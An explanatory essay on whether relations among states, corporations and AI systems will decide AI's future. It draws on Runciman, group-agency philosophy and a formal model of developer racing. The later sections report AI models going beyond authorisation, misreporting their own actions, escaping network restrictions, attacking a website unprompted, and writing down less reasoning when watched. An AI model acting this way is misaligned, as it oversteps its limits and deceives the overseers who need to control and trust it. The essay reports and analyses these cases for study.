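# States, companies and AI systems: which relations will decide the future of AI

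## The claim that states, companies and machines will decide AI's future

The British political theorist David Runciman argues that the future of artificial intelligence (AI) depends mostly on how AI systems, states and corporations deal with one another. He groups all three as artificial agents, meaning things that people made and that can decide and act in their own right. Most discussion of AI's future is instead about how people will relate to AI systems, including whether people can keep control of them, how far to trust them, and what happens to those who come to depend on them.

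The institutional view holds that states, companies and machines will decide AI's future. The rival direct-relations view holds that relations between people and AI systems (control, use, dependence, trust) will do most to shape it. The two sides disagree about how much each kind of relation matters. Both accept that people often talk to chatbots and that governments matter, so a single example can't settle the dispute. Settling it requires several cases and some agreement beforehand about what to look for in each.

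### Who builds frontier models

Companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, lists 95 notable models for 2025. Industry alone produced 87 of them and universities produced one. Fifty came from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and the list is hand-picked, so the totals are a poor guide to who is ahead. Quartz, reporting on the same survey, put Anthropic's best model just 2.7 percentage points ahead of its best Chinese competitor in March 2026.

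Developers, the companies and state bodies that train frontier models, need compute, the computing power to train and run those models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab about 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The error ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been using the most. With a million H100s, a lab could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

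OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI separately calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In that same quarter it took in $17 billion and made a net loss of $23.3 billion, according to a filing with the US securities regulator described in Nat Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026). In the filing, Anthropic said it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. Leaked figures from a few weeks earlier, reported in Big Technology's *Anthropic’s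 IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026), included $111.1 billion for Alphabet, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The largest of these sums is owed to Alphabet, which owns Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals.

Customers have made no such promise. Anthropic's filing describes its revenue as mostly consumption-based, with much of it outside any long-term contract. This gives the people and businesses who pay for AI some power over its makers, which tends to be overlooked because the other numbers are so large. A bank with a large account presumably has much more of this power than someone with a monthly subscription.

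All five of those developers belong to American companies and are subject first to American rules. According to Stanford HAI, the federal government is turning towards deregulation, while state legislatures have passed a record number of AI bills. The Chinese state both makes laws on AI and invests in it. Private investment in China came to $12.4 billion, against $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Quartz, but Chinese government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips.

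### From Hobbes's automaton to the "First Singularity"

Runciman tried out his idea on AI researchers in a talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017), and published it at full length in *The Handover* (2023). The book starts from the first page of *Leviathan*, the 1651 treatise on the state by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes asks there why a watch, or any other engine that moves itself by springs and wheels, should not count as having artificial life, since the heart is only a spring. He says human skill can go further and build the state, which he calls "an Artificiall Man; though of greater stature and strength than the Naturall".

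In *The Handover*, Runciman considers calling the state a robot, as this would imply if taken literally, but rejects the word because nobody can see or touch a state. He also rejects "AI", because Hobbes never credited the state with intelligence and thought people in crowds and parliaments were usually stupider than people alone. Runciman does credit the state with agency. Its decisions are no cleverer than those of the people in it, but their consequences reach far beyond anything one person could bring about. The literary agency InkWell Management still advertises the book on its website with the claim that the state is a robot.

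Hobbes wanted his machine, the state, to be reliable. He wrote in the aftermath of civil war and favoured monarchy, but he knew that a monarch could be a fool, so the state had to work even under a foolish one. Runciman sees the same reliability in the modern corporation, which outlives its staff and can carry out a decision over decades through people who had no part in making it.

Runciman next argues that modern states and corporations can be copied almost anywhere. Rome had a state and the Catholic Church has been a corporate body for two thousand years, but he says nobody could easily transplant these arrangements elsewhere. By contrast, Denmark and South Korea, which share little else, both grew rich on what looks like a common blueprint. This is the weakest part of his history. Two successes prove little about a blueprint that has also failed often, as Runciman half concedes when he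 says that copying looks easier than it is. Oliver Eagleton, an editor at the *New Left Review*, points out in his review that feudalism also spread across much of the globe, and that conquest and revolution explain much of the similarity between today's states. The rest of Runciman's argument doesn't need the blueprint, only the more modest point that these organisations keep working when the people in them change.

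Runciman calls the result the First Singularity. Futurists use "the Singularity" for a moment when machines transform human life beyond recognition, and Runciman replies that such a transformation has already happened once. After millennia of near stagnation, economic growth took off in the past two centuries and life expectancy more than doubled. He is vague about causes. He lists the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck among the other names people give the change, and claims only that states and corporations "facilitated" it. His account would be weak proof that they caused the change, but it is more useful as a precedent, because people built states and corporations for their own convenience, came to depend on them, and found their lives remade.

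States and corporations then built AI, and Runciman describes them as its creators as well as its forerunners. In a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis in November 2023 (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*), he gave the state most of the credit for the groundwork. He argued that the American military paid for the early internet and that only a state at war or in fear of one will waste money on such a scale. Today's compute figures support the claim about corporations better than the claim about states.

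States and corporations, two older kinds of artificial agent, already run the world that AI is entering, and Runciman concludes that the relationships among all three "are the ones that will decide our fate." In the same few pages of *The Handover*, he calls the behaviour of AI towards states and corporations an "equally pressing" question alongside its effect on people, which few people would dispute. A page later he makes the much bolder claim that "the merely human" will be relatively powerless over this future. The bolder claim is the one worth testing, because it could turn out to be false.

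### Why the institutions might matter more

History alone doesn't establish Runciman's bolder claim. States remade the world once, but that doesn't guarantee that they, rather than a billion users or the machines themselves, will decide what happens next. Runciman also needs a reason why institutions have more influence over the outcome than individuals do, and he offered several in the conversation with Lewis.

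One of Runciman's examples was in the news that week. OpenAI's board had just dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning him and with a minute's notice to Microsoft, one of the company's biggest investors. The board had six members, and a majority was enough. Runciman concluded that the internal structure of organisations matters as much as the algorithm in the machine or the brains of the people who build it. It is a good example, but the company's rules explain only how Altman could lose his job so suddenly. They don't explain his return within days, after most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave.

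Runciman's climate example is stronger. He cited an estimate, whose accuracy he did not vouch for, that about 70 percent of carbon emissions trace back to 100 corporations. Changing the habits of billions of people is very hard, but changing 100 corporations is, he said, only "very, very political". The same reasoning applies more strongly to AI, because even fewer companies are at the frontier and five cloud companies own most of the chips. A rule that binds a dozen firms affects nearly everyone who uses a frontier model. But making such a rule is political, which gives voters a role. If people can change the corporations through politics, they are less powerless than the bolder claim suggests.

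He also listed four ways the world might end: AI, climate change, engineered or accidental disease, and nuclear war. He said that all four are in the hands of states and corporations, and that if killer robots ever attack us, it will be because we first lost control of our political and economic machines. This is persuasive for nuclear war, since a president's order could kill millions only because a vast apparatus stands ready to carry it out. But in the case of AI, he assumes the point in dispute. A well-run company under a sensible government could still build a system that it fails to control, and then the fault would lie in the relation between the system and its makers.

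### Competition for AI, and cooperation without people

*The Handover* makes two distinct forecasts. The first is that states and corporations will compete for control of AI. Runciman thinks these battles will probably grow more intense over the century, and he sees relations between states and companies already taking different forms in China, the United States, the European Union and India. He leaves open whether AI will help states and companies shape the future as they wish or get in their way.

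He puts the second as a question: what if states, corporations and AI systems cooperate and leave human beings out of their considerations? They may have more in common with one another than with us. He says every state and corporation has so far been made up at least partly of people, but thinking machines may change that.

Conflict and cooperation among states, companies and AI systems would affect ordinary people very differently. A government in conflict with a company needs support from voters and courts, the company needs support from customers and staff, and each has a motive to expose what the other is doing. If all three cooperate, they no longer have these reasons to seek support or expose one another.

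The forecasts also differ in the role they give AI. In the first, AI is what governments and companies fight over, which could happen even if AI systems were as passive as oil fields. The second requires AI to be an agent in some serious sense, because it is a party to the arrangement. Evidence that governments and companies are fighting over AI is therefore no evidence that AI belongs in the same category as they do.

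The institutional view risks being impossible to disprove, because both quarrels between a government and a developer (competition) and agreements between them (cooperation) seem to support it. Testing the view requires stricter definitions of both forecasts. Competition should mean that a state and a company wanted different things from the same system and that their relative strength settled the matter. Cooperation should mean that both got what they wanted and that the people affected had no workable way to object. A dispute that public anger resolved, or whose outcome depended on what a model could or would do, should count against the view.

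The argument also allows for outcomes other than these two forecasts. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a favourable review, Blake Smith takes from the book that states and corporations will be our best means of restraining AI, once we have repaired them. He adds that humanity is not a coherent political actor, so there is no one-to-one contest between our species and AI. This point considerably strengthens the institutional view. Runciman has sounded less fatalistic since the book came out. The Technical University of Munich's announcement of a lecture he gave in the city (TUM, 2024) describes the future relationship as undecided and calls for extending to AI the checks and balances that societies built for governments and companies.

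### Can a group have a view of its own?

All of this assumes that saying a state or a company "decides" something means more than that certain officials or directors decided it. Philosophers who study group agency have a precise argument for this assumption, which many people find fanciful. The argument starts with a voting puzzle.

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) imagines three workers who own their company. They must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable. They judge as follows.

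| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Accept the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker is consistent, because each finds one condition unmet and so says no. But for each of the three conditions, a majority says it is met, while all three workers reject the conclusion that follows from them. Taken together, the majority's answers contradict the rule that all three workers accept.

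The group can go by the last column, which gives the verdict its members want but contradicts the group's own stated reasons. Or it can vote on the three conditions and accept what follows from them, which is a sacrifice that every member opposes. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. He and the philosopher Christian List proved that the problem is not limited to this example. When questions are logically connected, no voting rule can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of opinions from the members, always return a complete and consistent set of group opinions, weigh members equally, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question.

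Suppose a political party votes in March against raising taxes, in June for more defence spending, and in September on whether to spend more on everything else. A majority might well vote yes in September, but the party would then contradict its earlier votes and become a laughing stock. A group that wants others to take its purposes seriously must let its earlier commitments govern its later ones, even against its members' present wishes. Pettit calls this collectivizing reason. Once a group does it, the group's judgements can differ from those of all its members, and he concludes that such a group is a subject with beliefs and intentions of its own.

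Members can manipulate this procedure, though. Worker A, who wants the sacrifice rejected, can pretend to think the danger is trivial. The majority on the first question then changes to no, and the sacrifice is rejected. B and C could do the same on the conditions they accept. If members vote like this, the group's apparent reasoning is really bargaining among its members, and an observer would predict the group's behaviour better by studying the members. How much of a mind a group has may therefore depend on how hard its procedures are to manipulate, which surely differs between, say, a supreme court and a party committee.

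List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that companies, states and the more autonomous AI systems are all intentional agents. He counts something as an intentional agent if it represents how things are, has preferences about how they should be, and can act on its surroundings accordingly. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get some meets all three conditions. His evidence for companies and states is that social scientists can't do without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as maximising profit, and analysts of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List even calls group agents a special case of AI, with social instead of electronic hardware.

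So Runciman's comparison is more than a figure of speech, but the philosophers support only a limited version of it. Pettit's group agents have opinions only in the narrow area of their shared purposes, and they can't see or remember anything except through their members. Philosophers also disagree about how far to take the likeness. The programme for *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), an Oxford conference run by the Institute for Ethics in AI, included a keynote on organisational structure as a kind of AI technology and a talk by Toni Erskine on how to distinguish flesh-and-blood, institutional and synthetic moral agents to avoid holding the wrong one responsible.

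### Whose machine, and what it consists of

In *David Runciman's armchair politics*, the most hostile review of the book, Eagleton (2023) complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial", the central term in his argument, and uses it as though it meant "collective". Eagleton says Runciman then slides to "inhuman", and so concludes that nobody can make the state much more responsive to people's needs.

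Runciman's first chapter gives a partial answer. He cites the old description of automata as "made not born", and he describes the state as an agent that exists to act in the world and can do so in its own right. Together these give a definition, but one too thin to support the slide Eagleton objects to. An orchestra is made, and it acts as one body in a way that no player could alone, but nobody thinks it inhuman. If states are inhuman, that must be because of something particular about how they work, such as rules that forbid officials to make exceptions, and people can change those rules.

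Eagleton's other objection is to Runciman's claim that "we" handed over control of our lives. Eagleton asks whether "we" includes the Indians who died under British colonial rule or the Native Americans whom settlers massacred. He calls the history "Not a handover, but a smash-and-grab" because, he argues, the state was never independent of everyone but served a particular class, forcing open markets and securing cheap labour for it.

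Runciman's introduction names global wars, colonial exploitation and the ruin of the environment among the horrors that states and corporations unleash. He notes that the benefits spread widely but not fairly, and his first chapter dwells on the migrant workers who died building stadiums in Qatar while the architects came to no harm. But he can't use these passages to answer the charge about control. He says the human parts of the state "join in willingly", which is false of many of them. He also treats harm as what happens when the machine goes wrong, whereas Eagleton claims that much of it happened when the machine was working as its owners intended. This matters for AI because a decision attributed to a company may have been made by a founder with special voting shares, and one attributed to a state by a single minister and his friends.

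A simpler difficulty is that states and corporations consist of people and AI systems do not. Steve Donoghue, in Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*, calls this the central flaw of the comparison. List is more exact. He says that people constitute a group agent, so it can't act unless some of them act, but they only cause an AI system, as parents cause a child. Once the system is running, it may need little or nothing further from them. Its independence is still limited, because a frontier model runs on chips and in a data centre that somebody owns, and somebody pays to run it.

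Runciman knows about the difference, and Kirkus Reviews (2023) quotes him as saying later in the book that human beings are the source of the state's "ability to function". But the difference still weakens his use of history. For three hundred years, every order a state gave had to pass through people who could refuse it, leak it or carry it out badly. Whatever safety we have had around these machines may have depended heavily on those people. If so, we can learn little from the past about machines without people inside.

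The same difference makes relations among institutions look more important. In the conversation with Lewis, Runciman described nuclear deterrence as a game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it won't swerve. A state that leaves the launch decision to a machine is more convincing, because a machine has no qualms. He believes China and the United States are in an arms race that follows exactly this logic. If he is right, each government's reason for taking people out of the decision comes from the other government, not from anything its own citizens want. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces the people on whom economies and states depend, would be the same process on a larger scale.

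### The other view, and four questions

One argument for the direct-relations view is that winning a fight over AI is worthwhile for a state or company only if it gets a system that does what it is told. Alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, is still imperfect, and a misaligned system could be as dangerous when run by a careful ministry as by a reckless firm. Another argument is that everyday use has effects that no board or cabinet chose. OpenAI alone serves about a billion people, according to Epoch AI, and the changes in what they believe, which tasks they delegate and which skills they lose add up. People in institutions use AI too. An official who trusts a model's summary instead of reading the files changes how the state makes decisions, without any change in law or contract. On this view, states and companies largely determine who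 gets AI and when, but most of what makes the future good or bad happens between AI systems and the people who rely on them.

Four questions help to decide between the two views in any particular case.

1. Who decided? The answer should name people and offices before it names a state or a company. List's work on responsibility offers a way to sort them: some people carried out the decision, some had the authority to approve or stop it, and some designed the organisation or the system that produced it. If no one in any of these roles wanted the result, as in Pettit's workplace, then the institution itself was the agent in the sense that Runciman needs.

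2. What constrained them? A developer may hold back because of a law, a rival, a debt to a cloud company or a shortage of chips, and all of these favour the institutional view. It may also hold back because its model is unsafe or because its users would not put up with the change. Those reasons favour the direct-relations view.

3. Could ordinary people have changed the outcome? This one is easy to answer too generously. In principle voters can change anything, so the test should be whether there was a channel open to voters, employees or customers, whether they could have used it in time, and whether anyone who did use it got anywhere. People who win a new law do so through a state, and a defender of the institutional view will claim the case for that reason. But if the law would not have come without them, then the "merely human" was not powerless.

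4. Was the AI system's own behaviour a cause? Imagine an equally capable system that did exactly what its operators intended, and ask whether events would have gone the same way. If they would, AI was a prize or a tool in that case, whatever it may be in others. If they would not, the system was acting on its own account, and both views have a claim on the evidence: Runciman needs AI to be an agent, and his opponents say that controlling such an agent is the main problem. What happened next should help to decide between them. Either the outcome depended on whether people could correct the system, or it depended on which company or government had the power to use it, shut it down or take it away.

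## Racing between developers: a formal model and the training delays of 2026

Competition between developers seems to be the strongest case for the institutional view. If every developer would prefer to be careful but fears that a rival will overtake it, each one's caution depends on its rivals, and the good intentions of any one chief executive matter little. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of this problem. In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers voluntarily delayed training, which provides a rough test of the theory.

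### A race with two teams

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's precautions matter after that. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

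A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

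Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses s, the second team can overtake only by dropping its own precautions just below s − d, which makes up the gap through carelessness. Overtaking is then worth about s − d to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team gets 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking pays only if

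s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can therefore raise its precautions as far as d/e before the second team has a reason to pass it. If d/e is more than 1, the leader can choose complete safety without giving the second team that reason. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result, using ∆ for the gap.

Suppose d = 0.2 and e = 0.5. The leader chooses s = 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster, and the second team sits at 0.2. If the second team cut its precautions further it would win, but winning would be worth slightly less than 0.2, and it already gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind. If the leader became more careful it would lose to a team with precautions of only 0.2, and its payoff would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. So neither moves. (Less safe equilibria also exist, in which the second team is more reckless than it needs to be, but it gains nothing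 from this.)

If the enmity halves to e = 0.25, the leader chooses s = 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent, although neither team has become more capable. The limit d/e comes from the second team's calculation, so how careful the leader can be depends on the second team's enmity, meaning how much that team minds losing.

The leader also uses its whole lead for safety. In both examples, its level of precaution is exactly 0.2 higher than the second team's, which is the size of its lead. So the theory predicts voluntary caution, but competition limits how much.

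### More teams, and more information

The general version has n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking. The paper compares what happens when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, when they know only their own, and when they know everyone's.

The case of total ignorance is the easiest to work out. All teams choose the same s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. Its expected loss is ε/n, the added risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

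The other two cases take some calculus. With µ set at 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, the race is also more dangerous when all teams' capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, which happens much more often.

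Extra teams make the race slightly safer, however, if teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. With µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five. Public information can also be safer than private information when both µ and enmity are low.

Today's developers are probably nearest to the last column, since they sell models that anyone can compare. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust. They also note that secrecy lowers the risk in many of their cases but makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

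### A regulator, and safety that pays

Refinements suggested in the paper include unequal enmity, uncertain information and a race that unfolds over time. Readers on the web forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *ai arms race*, proposed adding a government regulator. They also pointed out that an unsafe AI may be ineffective, which gives teams a selfish reason to take some precautions. Both ideas are easy to add to the two-team race.

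Suppose a regulator forbids either team to go below s = 0.3, with d = 0.2 and e = 0.5 as before. The leader, already at 0.4, can now safely rise to 0.5 because the second team can no longer drop below 0.3 to overtake it. In general, the leader's level becomes d/e or the legal minimum plus d, whichever is higher, up to 1. A modest rule can therefore make even a developer that already exceeds it more careful. This works only if the rule binds the second team, which may be difficult if that team is in another country.

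If there is no regulator and each unit of precaution lowers a team's score by only half a unit, because careful work also improves the product, the second team must cut its precautions twice as far to close the same gap. The leader's level of precaution then doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. If precautions don't lower the score at all, the dilemma disappears.

Anthropic's strategy depends on this second change. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as they do on price or performance. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes one of his examples. He asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The commentary also objects that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, which encourages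 everyone else to race. The formal model gives some support to this objection, because a strong extra team near the front reduces the leader's lead and therefore the precautions the leader can take.

### What 272 experts thought of the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then change their minds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. One of these risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning rivalry between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

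The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest on the list. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 percent if organisations and governments took no new measures, compared with 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical countermeasures, they still put five risks above 10 percent, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power. Competitive dynamics was not among them, so the experts evidently think racing is easier to restrain than some of the other dangers.

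These figures are averages of opinion, and the threshold for a catastrophe is lower than the word suggests, since it includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, about a ninth of what Anthropic alone expects to spend in the coming years. It is also odd to rate racing separately from harms such as a cyberattack or a system out of control, since a race does its damage through them. The panel's view of responsibility is more useful. It put developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies first among those who should deal with AI's risks, and named users and the public as the most vulnerable. That is close to Runciman's picture of who has power over AI, although the panel was judging who ought to act rather than who can.

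### Everyone wants to slow down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

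OpenAI had already put the second team's reasoning into its rules. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. Rodriguez adds that every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to be the first to slow down.

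In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should now slow the improvement of their models. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that use tools to work through many steps of a task on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment research with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

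His plan has three steps. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would help, because some of these agreements raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

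According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, three rivals expressed support, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. President Donald Trump and China both rejected a slowdown. The rivals' support committed them to little, since none of the three had agreed to train anything more slowly. The promise about evaluators has also proved difficult to keep. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes evaluators working inside the laboratories without the full access they were supposed to have, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

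### The model OpenAI kept back

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, also known as Astra 6.1. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The confirmation came a day before the company's annual conference for developers, as Khaleej Times noted in *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

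Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. In tests it sometimes continued a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also misreported its actions more often than its predecessor did. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind these failures. OpenAI wanted the model to persist with hard tasks, but more persistence brought more risk of unauthorised behaviour.

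In this case the AI system's own behaviour was clearly a cause. An equally capable model that followed its instructions and reported its work honestly would presumably have gone on sale in October. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to release the actual model, but the company's safety staff stopped the release because of how the model behaved. This supports the direct-relations view, but only modestly, because a model that lies about what it has done is also a bad product, and customers who pay to hand over long tasks would have noticed.

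OpenAI still plans to use GPT-6.1 Astra as the basis for further training and for new models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). In the formal race, the prize goes to whoever first builds a transformative AI, and an unreleased model can still help to build one. By delaying the release, OpenAI gave up some sales and publicity, but much less of its research.

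A separate decision, again made in response to a system's behaviour, was a bigger setback for OpenAI. On September 20 an internal research model that OpenAI was training without internet access got round that restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Mint reports that the company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had better precautions in place.

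OpenAI's record is mixed. Rodriguez reports that the company had earlier paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it later withheld, was extremely good at hacking. Testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they could not establish whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI then released it.

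### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic followed on November 30, when Amodei announced in a second essay that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to strengthen its security and improve alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, he considered a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He promised to extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

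The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much smaller estimate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, and added that this was probably a slight underestimate. The figure comes from the group's simulation of AI progress, which predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding and, later, superintelligence (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). For this estimate, Lifland assumed that Anthropic would put off one pretraining run while the rest of its research continued.

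That assumption explains most of the difference between 42 days and two or three days. Researchers can keep testing ideas and improving existing models during the delay, and AI systems do a growing share of this work. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and thought help from AI was much of the reason.

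Amodei also announced a measure aimed at this help. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. He wants governments to require 60 to 90 days of every frontier developer. The same simulation makes these waiting periods look more effective than the training delay, because they apply again with each new model:

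| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the simulation to superintelligence and finds that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and that model is only slightly worse. They estimate that Amodei's proposals would gain far less than the year or two he had hoped for.

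All these numbers depend on one simulation, and Lifland stresses that the range of possible outcomes is wide. The AI Futures Project also wants a much stronger policy, a pause in AI research followed by negotiations with China. But the main point, that delaying one input to research achieves little if the other inputs keep arriving, holds even if the estimate is off by a good deal.

Häggström (2026) criticizes the announcement in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Even if six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, and nobody makes any progress during the 14-day wait for each one, the waits would add up to 84 days. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop unconditionally.

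Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how much Anthropic gave up. The company's October filing to investors had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk. Nobody outside the company can check when pretraining would have begun or when it does begin. Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including two new models on November 9, ten days before its shares started trading. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI. A major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, though it does suggest that they were not alarmed.

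### How well the theory fits

A voluntary slowdown is consistent with the race model, in which a leader gives up its lead for safety. Anthropic may have done something similar earlier in 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that it held back a model called Mythos from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. He reasons similarly about countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him as saying that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, which is very nearly the role of d in the model.

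The theory is worse at explaining why and when developers stop. It assumes that each team chooses its precautions once, knowing exactly how much risk will remain. OpenAI learned during a race that one model misled its users and another had escaped its restrictions, and it changed its plans each time. No value of d or e would have predicted what happened in those weeks in September. A better theory would let teams discover danger as they develop AI, which would sometimes make them stop, though competition would sometimes keep them going.

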